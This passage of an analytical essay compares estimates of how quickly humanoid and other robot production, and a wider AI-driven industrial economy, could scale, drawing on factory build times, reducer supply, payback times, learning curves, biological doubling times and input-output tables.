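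To make robots in quantity, a company has to construct a building, install and test precision equipment, work out the production process and train people to run the line. Denain and Rivière's best reference point is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money and demand, compared with the usual ten to twelve. In most Western countries, an equivalent project takes two years or more.

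Refitting an existing car plant is therefore most useful in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit of a US assembly plant takes six to ten months. Their example is Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which they say switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Ford was changing from one kind of car to another, so a switch to humanoids might well take longer. Until new or refitted plants open, total output can't grow much faster than it already was.

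Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory run by the American company Agility Robotics, to estimate how much floor space mass production would need. They assume that Agility will reach 60 percent of its target of 10,000 robots a year, which is 6,000 a year, or about 0.09 per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At 0.09 per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, the equivalent of 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

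This calculation depends heavily on Agility's target. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, between a fortieth and a twelfth of the assumed output. But a factory's output while it is starting up is a poor guide to its output once mature, and the similar figure for cars makes the estimate believable. A well-run robot plant might even do better, since a humanoid is far smaller than a car.

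If each of the 20 factories needs 2,000 construction workers, as a Tesla plant does, building them all at once would take 40,000 people. Running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, judging by battery and car plants. But Agility intends to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space, making 10 million humanoids a year would take nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. Even finding 800,000 workers would probably not be the main obstacle, because most of the jobs don't require advanced skills and companies could train people while building the factories.

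### Gears, screws and sensors

For each component, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output by the number used in one robot. This gives the maximum number of robots of that kind that could be built in a year if every unit went to them. Most components are so plentiful that they would hardly limit production. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 percent of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are also abundant.

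Servo motors, precision screws, torque sensors and high-resolution encoders (which measure the exact position of a joint) could become scarce if production of humanoid robots reached millions a year. The estimated supply of these parts would limit production to between 1.25 million and 4.5 million humanoids a year, depending on the part. Public data on these parts is patchy, so the true limits may be higher.

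Reducers, the sets of gears between a robot's motors and its joints, would run out first. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque. The reducer slows the motion and increases the torque, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

| Type of reducer | Typical place in a humanoid | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Ceiling on humanoids per year |
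|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The planetary ceiling is 500,000 humanoids a year (3 million divided by 6). That is about 30 times the output of 2025 but only about 10 times the output Counterpoint projects for 2026. If humanoid production kept doubling every seven months, it would reach the present ceiling around mid-2028.

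In practice the ceiling is lower because other machines use the same parts. Denain and Rivière's figures imply four planetary reducers in each quadruped, so the 81,000 quadrupeds of 2025 would have taken about 324,000. The remainder would have been enough for roughly 446,000 humanoids if no other machines used any.

More dexterous hands would also need more reducers. Tesla's latest designs put dozens of small actuators in the hands, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. If humanoids needed 36 strain wave reducers instead of 12, the ceiling for that type would fall from 1 million to about 330,000. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than existing suppliers mostly make. But warehouse work and light manufacturing seldom require the full range of human finger movements, and better software has already allowed robots with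 simple grippers to do precise work.

The potential growth rate of reducer production matters more than its present ceiling. Reducers must be accurate to micrometres, rather than the nanometres required for computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. In China, suppliers, robot makers and customers work close together and can revise designs quickly. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect that, without any shock, reducer output will at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030. They think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a large demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

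Newer evidence makes rapid growth look more likely. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* quotes an estimate by China Insights Consultancy that Chinese shipments of harmonic reducers (also called strain wave reducers) for robots will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. Ordinary demand would drive this 15-fold increase, but the starting base is much smaller than the 12 million strain wave reducers in Denain and Rivière's worldwide count. At 12 per robot, 20.7 million reducers would equip about 1.7 million humanoids if none went to industrial arms.

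Some suppliers expect to grow even faster. EYOU, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and told reporters it would ship over a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). A million joints would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids with 20 to 40 joints each. But this is a sales forecast made at a trade show, so it is better evidence of the company's plans than of its deliveries. Robot makers are also planning well beyond their present sales. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports that Unitree, the second-largest humanoid maker, has committed to a yearly capacity of 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds, more of each than the whole world made in 2025.

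### Three years after a shock

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in an example where the demand shock arrives at the end of 2027. They assume that the world is then making about 200,000 humanoids and about 500,000 quadrupeds a year. The humanoid figure still looks reasonable. Humanoid shipments ran at an annual rate of 64,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and if that rate doubled every nine months, it would pass 200,000 before the end of 2027.

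They then estimate the yearly rate of production that factories could reach by the end of 2030.

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

To make more than 15 million humanoids a year, companies would need unusually good luck with the supply of reducers and would probably have to settle for simple hands. Making a billion drones a year would require an enormous expansion in propeller production.

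The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million a year that Denain and Rivière get by applying wartime growth rates to the same starting point. Companies would spend much of 2028 building plants, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. Even so, output would grow from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million in three years, doubling every six to eight months, about as fast as US fighter and tank production grew during the war.

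Denain and Rivière attach no probabilities to these judgements. The factory times and the reducer ceiling have the best support, because they are based on existing projects and output. The 10- to 30-fold growth in reducers has the weakest support, because no precision-gear industry has yet had to grow that fast, and most of the humanoid forecast depends on it.

### Todd's billion robots a year

Other estimates of robot production are much higher. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a short set of calculations from January 2025, Todd argues that the world might build a billion humanoids a year within five years of solving the technical problems. In his takeaways from *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander refers readers to Todd for the number of robots that a rapid conversion of industry would produce.

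Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year. Manufacturers make about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that converted plants would be half as efficient, which leaves about 840 million, and rounds this to a billion. He expects enough demand for them because he thinks a humanoid would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run.

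The five-year figure is for converting existing car plants. Todd thinks expansion would take much longer if companies couldn't use those plants. He estimated that companies were then making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If output doubled every year, it would take 17 years to reach a billion. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a sceptic in a discussion with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra similarly expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

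Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car plant could make, because a humanoid has many more motors and joints than a car, and these take machine time. When a commenter raised this in the forum thread *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Todd agreed he should have allowed for twice as much processing. He also accepted that people would still want cars, but replied that converting half the plants would yield half a billion robots. With both corrections, the total is a little over 200 million a year. Todd regards such changes as minor because he was only estimating the order of magnitude.

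Estimates based on floor space are lower. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, a car plant would make about 0.9 humanoids for each car it used to make, compared with more than nine by Todd's method. At that lower rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield around 80 million humanoids a year. The true figure may be between the two, since humanoids don't need the huge presses that stamp car bodies, but a plant can't simply replace each ton of cars with a ton of robots.

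Components are a bigger problem for Todd's number. At six planetary reducers per robot, building a billion humanoids a year would require 6 billion reducers a year, 2,000 times present output. To get there in five years, reducer production would have to double every five and a half months, as fast as American tank production grew in the war, and sustain that rate throughout. Todd mentions that a sensor or other part might become a bottleneck, and in the thread he adds another commenter's suggestion that the batteries would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

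A reader of the original post who writes about manufacturing from a practical point of view objects that factories are rarely the limit. Car plants depend on surrounding suppliers, and production stops when one part fails to arrive. The reader compares humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making machines, which skilled workers assemble by hand, and predicts that humanoids will take 20 years to go from laboratory to mass production. Part of this is already out of date, because AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, completed its 10,000th robot in March 2026, having doubled its total in three months. However, none of these robots can yet replace a human worker at most tasks, and the point about suppliers agrees with Denain and Rivière's finding on reducers.

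### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* describes production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is just over 1 percent of Todd's billion. At one robot per car, this would take the equivalent of about 13 percent of the world's car plants. The scenario therefore requires far fewer robots than Todd's total, but a much faster build-up than Denain and Rivière think people could achieve.

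| Estimate | Kind of robot | Yearly output | Time needed | Who runs the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, clearly achievable | Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 3 years after a demand shock | People |
| Denain and Rivière, plausible | Humanoids | 5–10 million | 3 years after a demand shock | People |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | All kinds | 12 million | About 1 year after superintelligence | Superintelligence |
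| Todd, with car plants | Humanoids | About 1 billion | Perhaps under 5 years | People |
| Todd, without car plants | Humanoids | 1 billion | 17 years | People |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a robot. If vacuum cleaners and drones are included, the world already made about 50 million robots in 2025, or over 4 million a month. That total closes the gap but has little to do with building factories. A fairer comparison counts both humanoids and quadrupeds. Denain and Rivière's plausible ranges for the two add up to between 13 and 25 million robots a year, which is more than *AI 2027* requires. Making 13 million would take about 21 times the present supply of planetary reducers, which is within their 10- to 30-fold range, but making 25 million would take 40 times.

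These totals still take three years to reach. If production of humanoids, quadrupeds and industrial arms started growing at wartime rates on the day of the shock, with no wait for new factories, then after one year the world would be making about a million humanoids, 2 million quadrupeds and 1.5 million arms a year. The total, between 4 and 5 million, is little more than a third of the scenario's rate of a million robots a month. Counting self-driving cars or simple stationary machines as robots could make up the rest, but reaching that rate would then be much less impressive.

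AI management could close more of the gap. If it made every step in Denain and Rivière's expansion three times as fast, then after one year the world would be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. Including quadrupeds, the total would exceed 12 million. The scenario therefore needs about a threefold speed-up, less than the fivefold one it assumes. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the process 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in the historical record. At twice the speed, reaching the same output would take 18 months.

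But the speed-up has to apply to every step. Refitting a car plant would have to take two to three months instead of six to ten, and reducer makers would have to install and test their new machines just as quickly. Twelve million humanoids of the standard design would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times the present supply. A superintelligence might find it easier to design robots that use fewer reducers than to expand supply that much. If each robot needed only two, supply would have to grow eightfold. Some designs already use no reducers in certain joints. In a robotic hand by the Chinese firm BrainCo, for example, motors drive the fingers directly. Special economic zones could also help if permits account for much of the difference between nine months in China and two years in the West.

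A commenter in the forum thread expects far more from superintelligence. The commenter thinks it could plan within a week how to refit existing factories to make a million humanoids a year, that people would need six months to carry out the plan, and that output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Reaching a million a year on that schedule is modest compared with *AI 2027*, but reaching a billion would require output to grow a thousandfold in the remaining six months, doubling about every two and a half weeks. The commenter doesn't explain where the parts would come from.

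Robots that build factories would probably close little of the gap in the first year. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, 20 large factories need at most 160,000 people to build and run them, and companies can hire that many. Robots could keep these factories and the reducer makers' plants running through the night, but this would add little where people already work in shifts. In the thread, Todd also doubts that a robot workforce would make a large difference at first, while there are plenty of human workers. It would matter more as production grew. At the same ratio of workers to robots, assembling a billion humanoids a year would take 4 to 12 million people, and the mines and component plants supplying the assembly factories would need many more.

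## Rough estimates from payback times, learning curves and biology

Denain and Rivière's survey leaves out robots that build more robots. In May 2025, Davidson and Hadshar tried to estimate the speed of that feedback loop in a research note for Forethought. They ask how long machines would take to produce goods worth as much as the machines themselves, if AI supplied the skill and physical technology stayed the same as today. They call the note rough and have limited confidence in its methods.

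### Three stages of growth

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones or other sensors. This needs no new robots, so it could begin before the other stages.

They get the tenfold gain from this stage by multiplying three factors. Individual workers become about twice as productive, firms become about three times as productive through better planning, and the manual workforce doubles as office workers move into manual jobs. That makes 12, which they round down to 10. The estimate for workers draws on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which workers three standard deviations above the mean (about one in 740) produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. For firms they go only two standard deviations above the mean, because AI can't quickly replace a firm's old equipment. That gives 1.7 to 3.7 times the average.

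The first two factors probably overlap, since some firms do better partly because they have better workers. The result is also sensitive to each guess. With factors of 1.5 for workers and 1.7 for firms, and a manual workforce only 20 percent larger, output would rise about threefold.

Readers of the forum copy disagreed about whether the tenfold estimate was too high or too low. One objected that the calculation assumes a normal distribution of ability, which rules out workers who are many times better than average. Todd replied that studies usually find roughly normal distributions, with clear exceptions mainly in elite knowledge work. Another reader noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions would add little there, and that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. A third thought the gain could exceed tenfold in poor countries,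 where AI could train and direct low-paid workers. One author agreed that the estimate fits the US best, but added that instruction alone might not bring most workers up to the level of the best.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. Many would be humanoid at first, because most existing equipment is designed for human workers, but later factories could be designed for robots of other shapes. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first capable robots to specialise in making more robots, since that work would be so valuable.

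The third stage is nanotechnology, here meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their volume. A cube a tenth as wide has ten times as much surface per unit of volume, so it can take in materials more quickly for its size. A forum reader pointed out that tiny machines lose much of this advantage once they pile up, because heat from the middle of the pile still has to escape through the outside.

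The boundaries between the stages are loose. One author conceded to readers that AI might skip the robots and go straight to nanotechnology or small engineered organisms.

### What factories produce for their cost

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of the first doubling time for autonomous factories. The one they trust more compares the value of a factory's buildings and equipment with the value the factory adds each year, which is its sales minus the materials and services it buys. A factory that cost $1 billion and adds $1 billion a year could, in principle, produce the value of another such factory in a year.

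US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the yearly value gives 2.1 years. (The note prints billions instead of trillions, and its summary table has the ratio upside down, but its worked example uses it correctly.)

Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and robots would cost something too. If they cost as much as people, only $1.3 trillion a year would be left for expansion, and the doubling time would rise from 2.1 years to 4.2. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They then suppose that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to about a year or less.

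The official figures therefore support about two years, but the shorter estimate depends on a guess about management. Davidson and Hadshar base that guess on their first-stage factors for workers and firms. Those factors would give a sixfold gain, which they reduce because new factories are hard to build quickly.

The robot economy would also need industries other than manufacturing. Suppose manufacturers contribute 80 percent of the value of a new machine, and the rest comes from power companies, mines and railways that need $5 of capital for every dollar of value they add in a year. The average capital requirement then rises from $2.1 to about $2.7, and the estimate from 25 months to 32. Input-output tables allow this correction industry by industry. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and another researcher with suggesting the comparison of capital and output. Binder's later work with those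 tables is a more careful version of the same idea, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

Both estimates assume that the owners reinvest all output. In the forum discussion, one author acknowledged that people now reinvest only about a fifth of it. At that rate, each doubling would take about five times as long.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

The second estimate is for a scenario in which capable humanoid robots, controlled by AI as skilled as the most productive workers, suddenly become available tomorrow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive in each, so its work would be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. They put the cost of a humanoid at $100,000, within a range of $30,000 to $150,000. At $100,000, the payback time would be five months.

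They don't believe the robot population could double that quickly, for two reasons. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. A rapidly growing industry would have to build new factories and recover their cost much sooner. Second, building factories faster costs more. A factory takes one to two years to build, and doubling the robot population in five months would require building them in weeks.

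Suppose the factory charge makes up $20,000 of the robot's $100,000 cost. If robots and factories have to pay for themselves in T years instead of ten, the charge rises to $20,000 × 10/T, and the full cost of a robot is $80,000 + $200,000/T. The robot earns $240,000 × T in that time. Earnings equal cost when T is about 1.1 years, so the payback time rises from 5 months to 13. If the factory charge made up the entire $100,000, T would still be only about two years. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar range of one to two years, then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's present cost pays for human cognitive work that AI would do almost for free.

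Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling at around a year in the main text, but end the appendix with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades." Todd's 17-year estimate also uses a doubling time of one year, but he starts from present humanoid production, whereas they expect existing factories to switch to making robots during the transition.

Robots have become cheaper since the note appeared. According to Binder, Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. In his example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour repays its cost in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The factory charge matters even more at this price. If the charge is again a fifth of the robot's cost, the same calculation as before gives a payback time of about six months.

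All of these calculations value a robot's work at today's human wages. Millions of robots would drive those wages down, which could lengthen the payback time in dollars even if each robot made as many parts as before. The limit on physical growth is the amount of robot work, machine time and material needed to build a new robot and its share of a factory. Dollar payback times are a reasonable guide to that limit only while prices stay close to today's.

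### From payback time to doubling time

Payback time and doubling time are different, although the note treats them as the same. If a machine's owner saves its output and buys a second machine when the first has paid for itself, the stock doubles in one payback time. If the owner reinvests continuously, new equipment starts producing before the first machine has paid for itself. With a payback time of P years, the stock then grows at a continuous rate of 1/P and doubles in P × ln 2, or about 0.69 × P, years. A payback time of one year gives a doubling time of 8.3 months.

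A construction lag, by contrast, slows growth. Spending today pays for a factory that opens L years from now, when the economy is larger, so the factory adds proportionally less. The growth rate r then satisfies r = e^(−rL)/P. The table gives the resulting doubling times for the stock of machines.

| Payback time | No construction lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.5 months | 6.5 months | 9 months |
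| 1 year | 8 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 2 years | 17 months | 20 months | 24 months |

A lag of about half the payback time cancels the gain from continuous reinvestment. Payback time is therefore a fair approximation of doubling time for factories that pay for themselves in one or two years and take six months to a year to build. It is a poor approximation for a robot with a payback time of five months, because with a one-year lag the stock of robots would take nearly twice the payback time to double.

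### A factory's weight in cars

AI 2027 checks the first doubling time using weight instead of money. A modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might also be able to reproduce itself in less than a year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland show the calculation in a footnote. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 590,000 tons, though it probably weighs less because a tall building needs stronger supports. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. On these figures, it produces its own weight in cars in under five months.

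But a car plant can't make the presses, furnaces and machine tools it contains. It also does only the last part of the work. Steel, glass and battery cells come from other plants, which in turn depend on mines and power stations. Suppose every ton of product has to pass through a mine, a mill, a parts factory and an assembly plant, and each of these processes its own weight in five months. The four together would need 20 months to produce their combined weight, even if the assembly plant could make mines and mills instead of cars.

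Weight can also mislead in the other direction, because much of a factory's weight is concrete and structural steel, which take far less work per ton than a car does. The comparison shows that one stage of manufacturing can process material very quickly, but it is only weak evidence of how fast the whole chain could copy itself.

Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that raw materials would run out. While the robot economy was still small, it could buy from human-run mines, and by the time it outgrew them, superintelligences would have found new deposits and developed better ways to process ore.

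A forum reader was more worried about how long it takes to open a mine. Exploration often lasts more than a decade, followed by nearly two years of planning and permits and another two and a half of construction. One of Forethought's authors replied that a mine that takes three years to build doesn't limit growth to one doubling every three years. If the number of robots doubles every year, they can build enough mines in each three-year cycle to multiply capacity eightfold. This is correct, but the robots would have to start each round of mines when their economy was an eighth of its eventual size, so mine construction would take up eight times the share of resources it would without the delay. The author thought the economy could manage this because mines cost much less than other industrial capital.

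### Learning from experience

Davidson and Hadshar expect each doubling to take less time than the last because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. A learning curve shows how much unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same output pays for twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

They found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected figures for other industries. The right-hand column shows each figure as the fall in cost per doubling.

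| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50 percent |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29 percent |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50 percent |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21 percent |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97 percent |
| Robots (an investment firm's figure, without raw data) | 1 | 50 percent |

The figure for chips puzzled one reader, who pointed out that transistor costs fall by only 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of production. The figures differ because, for chips and the whole economy, the underlying study tracks doublings of cumulative research spending, not of units produced. Davidson and Hadshar therefore have to assume that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. They consider this reasonable, because more robots would provide more data and could run more experiments.

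Outcomes differ greatly across their range of one to five doublings. In the table below, the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles in steps.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time to grow eightfold | Time to grow a thousandfold | Date the doublings approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 3 | 3 years | 5.4 years | Year 6 |
| 5 | 3 years | 7.5 years | Year 10 |
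| No learning | 3 years | 10 years | None |

The middle case is the earlier example, in which each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the total time (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... years) approaches six years. In any real economy, resources or physics would prevent growth from reaching that limit. If the speed-up came gradually instead of in steps, each doubling would take 79 percent as long as the last, and the limit would be just under five years. Acceleration makes no difference to the first eightfold expansion unless the learning curve is at the steep end of the range.

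Lower costs speed up growth only to the extent that cost limits it. Suppose a factory has a payback time of one year and takes six months to build. Halving its cost halves the payback time, but if construction still takes six months, growth is only 1.6 times as fast.

Slow learning in one part of the economy could also hold back the rest. Davidson and Hadshar list this as one of their main uncertainties, because the learning curve for factories or infrastructure may be flatter than the one for robots. Suppose robots account for a tenth of the cost of expansion and their cost halves with every doubling, while the cost of everything else halves only once in five doublings. After five doublings, robots cost a thirty-second of what they did, but the total cost of expansion has fallen only to 45 percent of what it was.

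This is a realistic concern because cumulative production doubles fastest in new industries. When they wrote, companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, so that total could double many times within a few years. Steel mills have already produced so much that even a large expansion would bring few doublings.

One forum reader thought the note broadly matched *AI 2027* but was perhaps two to four times slower. The reader questioned whether human learning curves apply to superintelligence, since a system that learns faster should need fewer doublings to halve a cost. A co-author replied that the curve might keep the same slope. If superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, it would reach the same speed with 10 billion robots as people would with 100 billion. A tenfold gain in experience is about 3.3 doublings, so if cost halves every three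 doublings, the gain would roughly double the growth rate once.

The reader then imagined a robot company run by ten-year-olds, which would probably never match Tesla's costs, even after making ten times as many robots. The author agreed that the children would plateau, and that people might too while superintelligence kept improving. The reader also suggested that ancient builders might have needed a thousand failed attempts to design a rope bridge that modern engineers, who know the physics, could get right the first time. The author conceded that superintelligence might discover a better way of doing research, much as people discovered the scientific method, and that the gain could be very large.

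This leaves the slope of the curve quite uncertain. The bridge example shows that theory can replace much trial and error when engineers understand the physics well. Theory helps less when small impurities or wear over time cause failures, because engineers would still have to run the process and measure the results.

### Does biology set a speed limit?

Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of living things to estimate how fast an industrial explosion could eventually become. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. In warm conditions, a fly matures in about a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If all the eggs survived, a pair could have 100 adult offspring after eight days, which implies a doubling time of less than a day and a half. Rat populations, a more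 cautious comparison, double in about six weeks in good conditions.

AI 2027 goes further and describes a hypothetical species of engineered algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans within two months. Other organisms would turn the algae into useful products for floating factories. The arithmetic is sound, since a single cell ten micrometres across would need about 82 doublings, or 41 days, to cover the ocean surface. But the calculation assumes that every cell always has enough light and nutrients, which would be hard to provide in the open sea.

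Davidson and Hadshar originally described doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. The reader argued that the cheetah isn't an upper bound on the speed of vehicles, and that the fruit fly should likewise be a lower bound on how fast machines could eventually multiply. One of the two agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but didn't accept that biology sets a lower bound. Superintelligence might improve on evolution, but a fruit fly can't make a steel mill, and machines that can make everything in a modern economy may have to multiply more slowly.

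Animals also have an advantage over factories because their food contains ready-made organic compounds. Another reader estimated that an animal needs about 1 megajoule of energy to grow a kilogram of body mass, whereas industry needs around 100 megajoules to make a kilogram of equipment from rock. If industrial equipment processes 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, it would take between four months and three years to process the energy needed to replace itself.

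One author replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within days. The reader accepted this but noted that duckweed is very simple and gets its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, without smelting ore. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an economy that depends on metal could grow as quickly.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether learning could make robots double at biological speeds before the robots used up the available energy. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. If each robot needed 100 watts, like a human body, 5 percent of that sunlight could run 10^14 of them. This is where Davidson and Hadshar get their billionfold limit on growth, which is nine tenfold increases. If doubling became ten times faster after every five of those increases, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days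 by the time robots reached the limit. If it took three increases, the doubling time would fall to about nine hours, and if it took only one, robots would double about 30 times a second.

That last result is impossible, since nobody could even move the materials into place in that time. Learning curves are a poor guide to the late stages of an expansion because they record how costs fell over a limited range of production. Extending them by a factor of a billion ignores the minimum time that physical processes take.

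### An engineering estimate for energy

One can instead estimate a physical limit by designing a system and adding up what it requires. A forum reader suggested starting with the energy payback time of solar panels, the time a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. The reader put this at one to four years and concluded that a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself any faster. Others objected that the figure applies only to current panels.

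In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates how much better solar panels could become. He starts from the fact that an economy can't grow faster than its energy supply, so its continuous growth rate is at most one divided by the energy payback time. If solar power has a payback time of 1.57 years, as he estimates from US production data, the energy supply can double in 1.09 years at best (1.57 × ln 2).

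Manufacturers build today's solar panels to last about 25 years, and most of the weight is there to make them durable. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build the next ones, so Binder designs one to last a single year. It is a thin polymer film containing two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material. Machines unroll the film on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. It delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in just over a day.

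A complete power system also needs cables, converters and storage for the night. For a system that stores energy in iron-air batteries and sends power 1,000 kilometres, the payback time rises to about ten days. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes, which gives a minimum doubling time of about 16 days. For his other designs, it ranges from 9 to 23 days. Even with a further 12-day delay at every step in the supply chain, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

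This supports doubling times of weeks much more strongly than the rat or the fruit fly does, because it accounts for materials that an industrial economy could use. Algae reproduce faster, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Nanotechnology would still need to store and transmit energy, although Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days if tiny machines did all their work where they collected their energy.

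However, the result covers only energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow growth much, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing. The design also depends on perovskite panels of a kind not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested its main battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, whereas a year of service is 8,760 hours.

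Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more studies of this kind. It accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double very quickly, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI because a different organism would give a different answer. It proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. The assumptions would include the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what machines they can control. It describes Binder's study of energy as the only known public example.

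Epoch AI gives two cases in which engineers worked out a technology long before it existed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a satellite communications network about 19 years before one existed. Epoch admits that it chose successful examples, and many similar proposals may have failed. Both men also correctly predicted what was physically possible, which is easier than predicting when someone would build it.

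People can't anticipate a superintelligence's ideas, so Epoch's approach is to model a billion AIs with the abilities of top human experts instead. If these AIs could develop a technology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones could too. Even if they couldn't, the study would show which further abilities matter.

Binder assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering progress, and calculates how fast the finished system could grow. He doesn't estimate how quickly AI could make that progress. For the battery catalyst, AI might propose thousands of candidates in a day and find most of the failures with simulations or accelerated tests. But if those tests turned out to be unreliable, somebody would have to run the best candidates for a year to see whether they last that long, and each new round of candidates could add another year.

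## Estimates from input-output tables

Forethought's estimate that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year is based on manufacturing alone. Binder's four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is the most detailed attempt to include the other industries that factories depend on. The first part calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with present methods. The others cover how long it would take to get there from today's economy, how much other methods would speed it up, and how quickly the energy supply could expand.

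### What the tables record

An input-output table has a column for each industry, listing what that industry buys from the others. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The calculation needs both kinds of table, because a smelter uses up electricity but keeps its furnaces for years.

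Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. War planners funded the tables because they wanted to know how fast industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union. Building more aircraft requires more aluminium, which requires more electricity and therefore more generators. The tables let planners calculate all these requirements before anything ran short.

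The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute the maximum rate at which an economy can grow if all its output goes back into production. The calculation excludes most consumer goods because they aren't needed to produce other goods.

### A worked example with machines and steel

Suppose an economy has only two industries, and nothing wears out. To make one machine a year, the machine maker needs a stock of 1 machine and uses up half a unit of steel. To make one unit of steel a year, the steel mill needs 0.8 machines. Half a unit of steel therefore ties up 0.4 machines in the mill, so it takes 1.4 machines altogether to add one machine a year. If every new machine goes back to work, the growth rate is

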